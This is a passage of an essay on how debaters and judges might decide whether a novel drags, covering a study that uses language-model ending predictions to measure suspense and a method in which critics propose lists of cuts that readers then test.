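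Other definitions start from what readers expect. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, argue that readers don't experience a story as an average of scores for separate qualities. They note that AI judges using a popular scoring scheme rate AI-written stories above fiction from the *New Yorker*. Their alternative measures how hard a story's ending is to predict. Starting a tenth of the way through the story, a language model writes 100 possible endings after each sentence, and a second model counts how many don't match what actually happens.

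In the last fifth of the *New Yorker* stories, 61% of the predictions were still wrong, compared with 22% for AI stories. A critic might reasonably say that a story drags if it goes on long after readers have guessed the ending.

It would be riskier to say that a story drags whenever the predictions stop changing. In Petrushevskaya's *New Yorker* story "Poor Girl", about 93% of predictions were wrong on average, and the figure hardly changed from beginning to end. By that definition the whole story drags, even though its readers never find out early how it will end. The measure also has little human evidence behind it so far. Five experts' ratings of tension had a rank correlation of 0.66 with it, but they rated only six stories. The measure also suits a debate badly, because checking the prediction at one point means reading everything before it.

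Underwood argues that one researcher's definition of something like suspense means little until several people recognise it as suspense. Debaters could likewise ask readers of a few dozen other novels where they lost interest, then check which definition of dragging best predicts their answers. This would take a lot of reading, but later debates could reuse the result.

The debaters should agree on a definition before they know which novel they will argue about. Otherwise each will pick the one that gives the verdict they want. If they can't agree, the judge can still report that 55% of the scenes change nothing and let readers decide whether that is too many.

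### Cutting the book

A critic can also avoid definitions by producing a shorter version of the novel, much as a critic of a program can produce a rival design. If the critic rewrites the prose, readers may prefer the new version because its sentences are better. Allowing only deletions is fairer, and the exhibit is then just a list of cuts.

The judge can check with little effort whether the plot still makes sense after the critic's cuts. If the critic has cut the scene with the letter, the defender can quote the later scene in which the son finds it. If the defender can't find any passage that stops making sense, the judge has good reason to think that the cut pages weren't necessary to the plot.

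A list of cuts also deals with a weakness in counting scenes one at a time. Suppose two scenes each reveal that the butler owns a gun. The author could cut either one without harm, so a scene-by-scene count might mark both as useless, but cutting both would leave the murder unexplained. If a critic who has to commit to all the cuts together makes this mistake, the defender can show it.

Finding out whether the shorter book drags less takes far more work. Suppose the critic cuts a 90,000-word novel to 60,000 words. At 260 words a minute, the original takes nearly six hours to read and the short version nearly four. Reading one version affects how a person reads the other, so each version needs its own readers. If 60% of readers would say that the original drags and 40% would say so of the short version, detecting the difference reliably takes about 95 readers of each, or about 900 hours of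 reading in total. AI readers would be much cheaper, but somebody would first have to show that they rate the same passages as boring as people do.

If the readers find the short version less slow, the critic has shown that the novel could move faster, but not that the short version is better. If they don't, the critic may have cut the wrong third.

The chapter in which the soldiers bury their dead would be an easy one to cut by mistake. No later event depends on it, so the defender can't quote a passage that stops making sense without it. But readers of the short version would go straight from one battle to the next, and the second might mean less to them.
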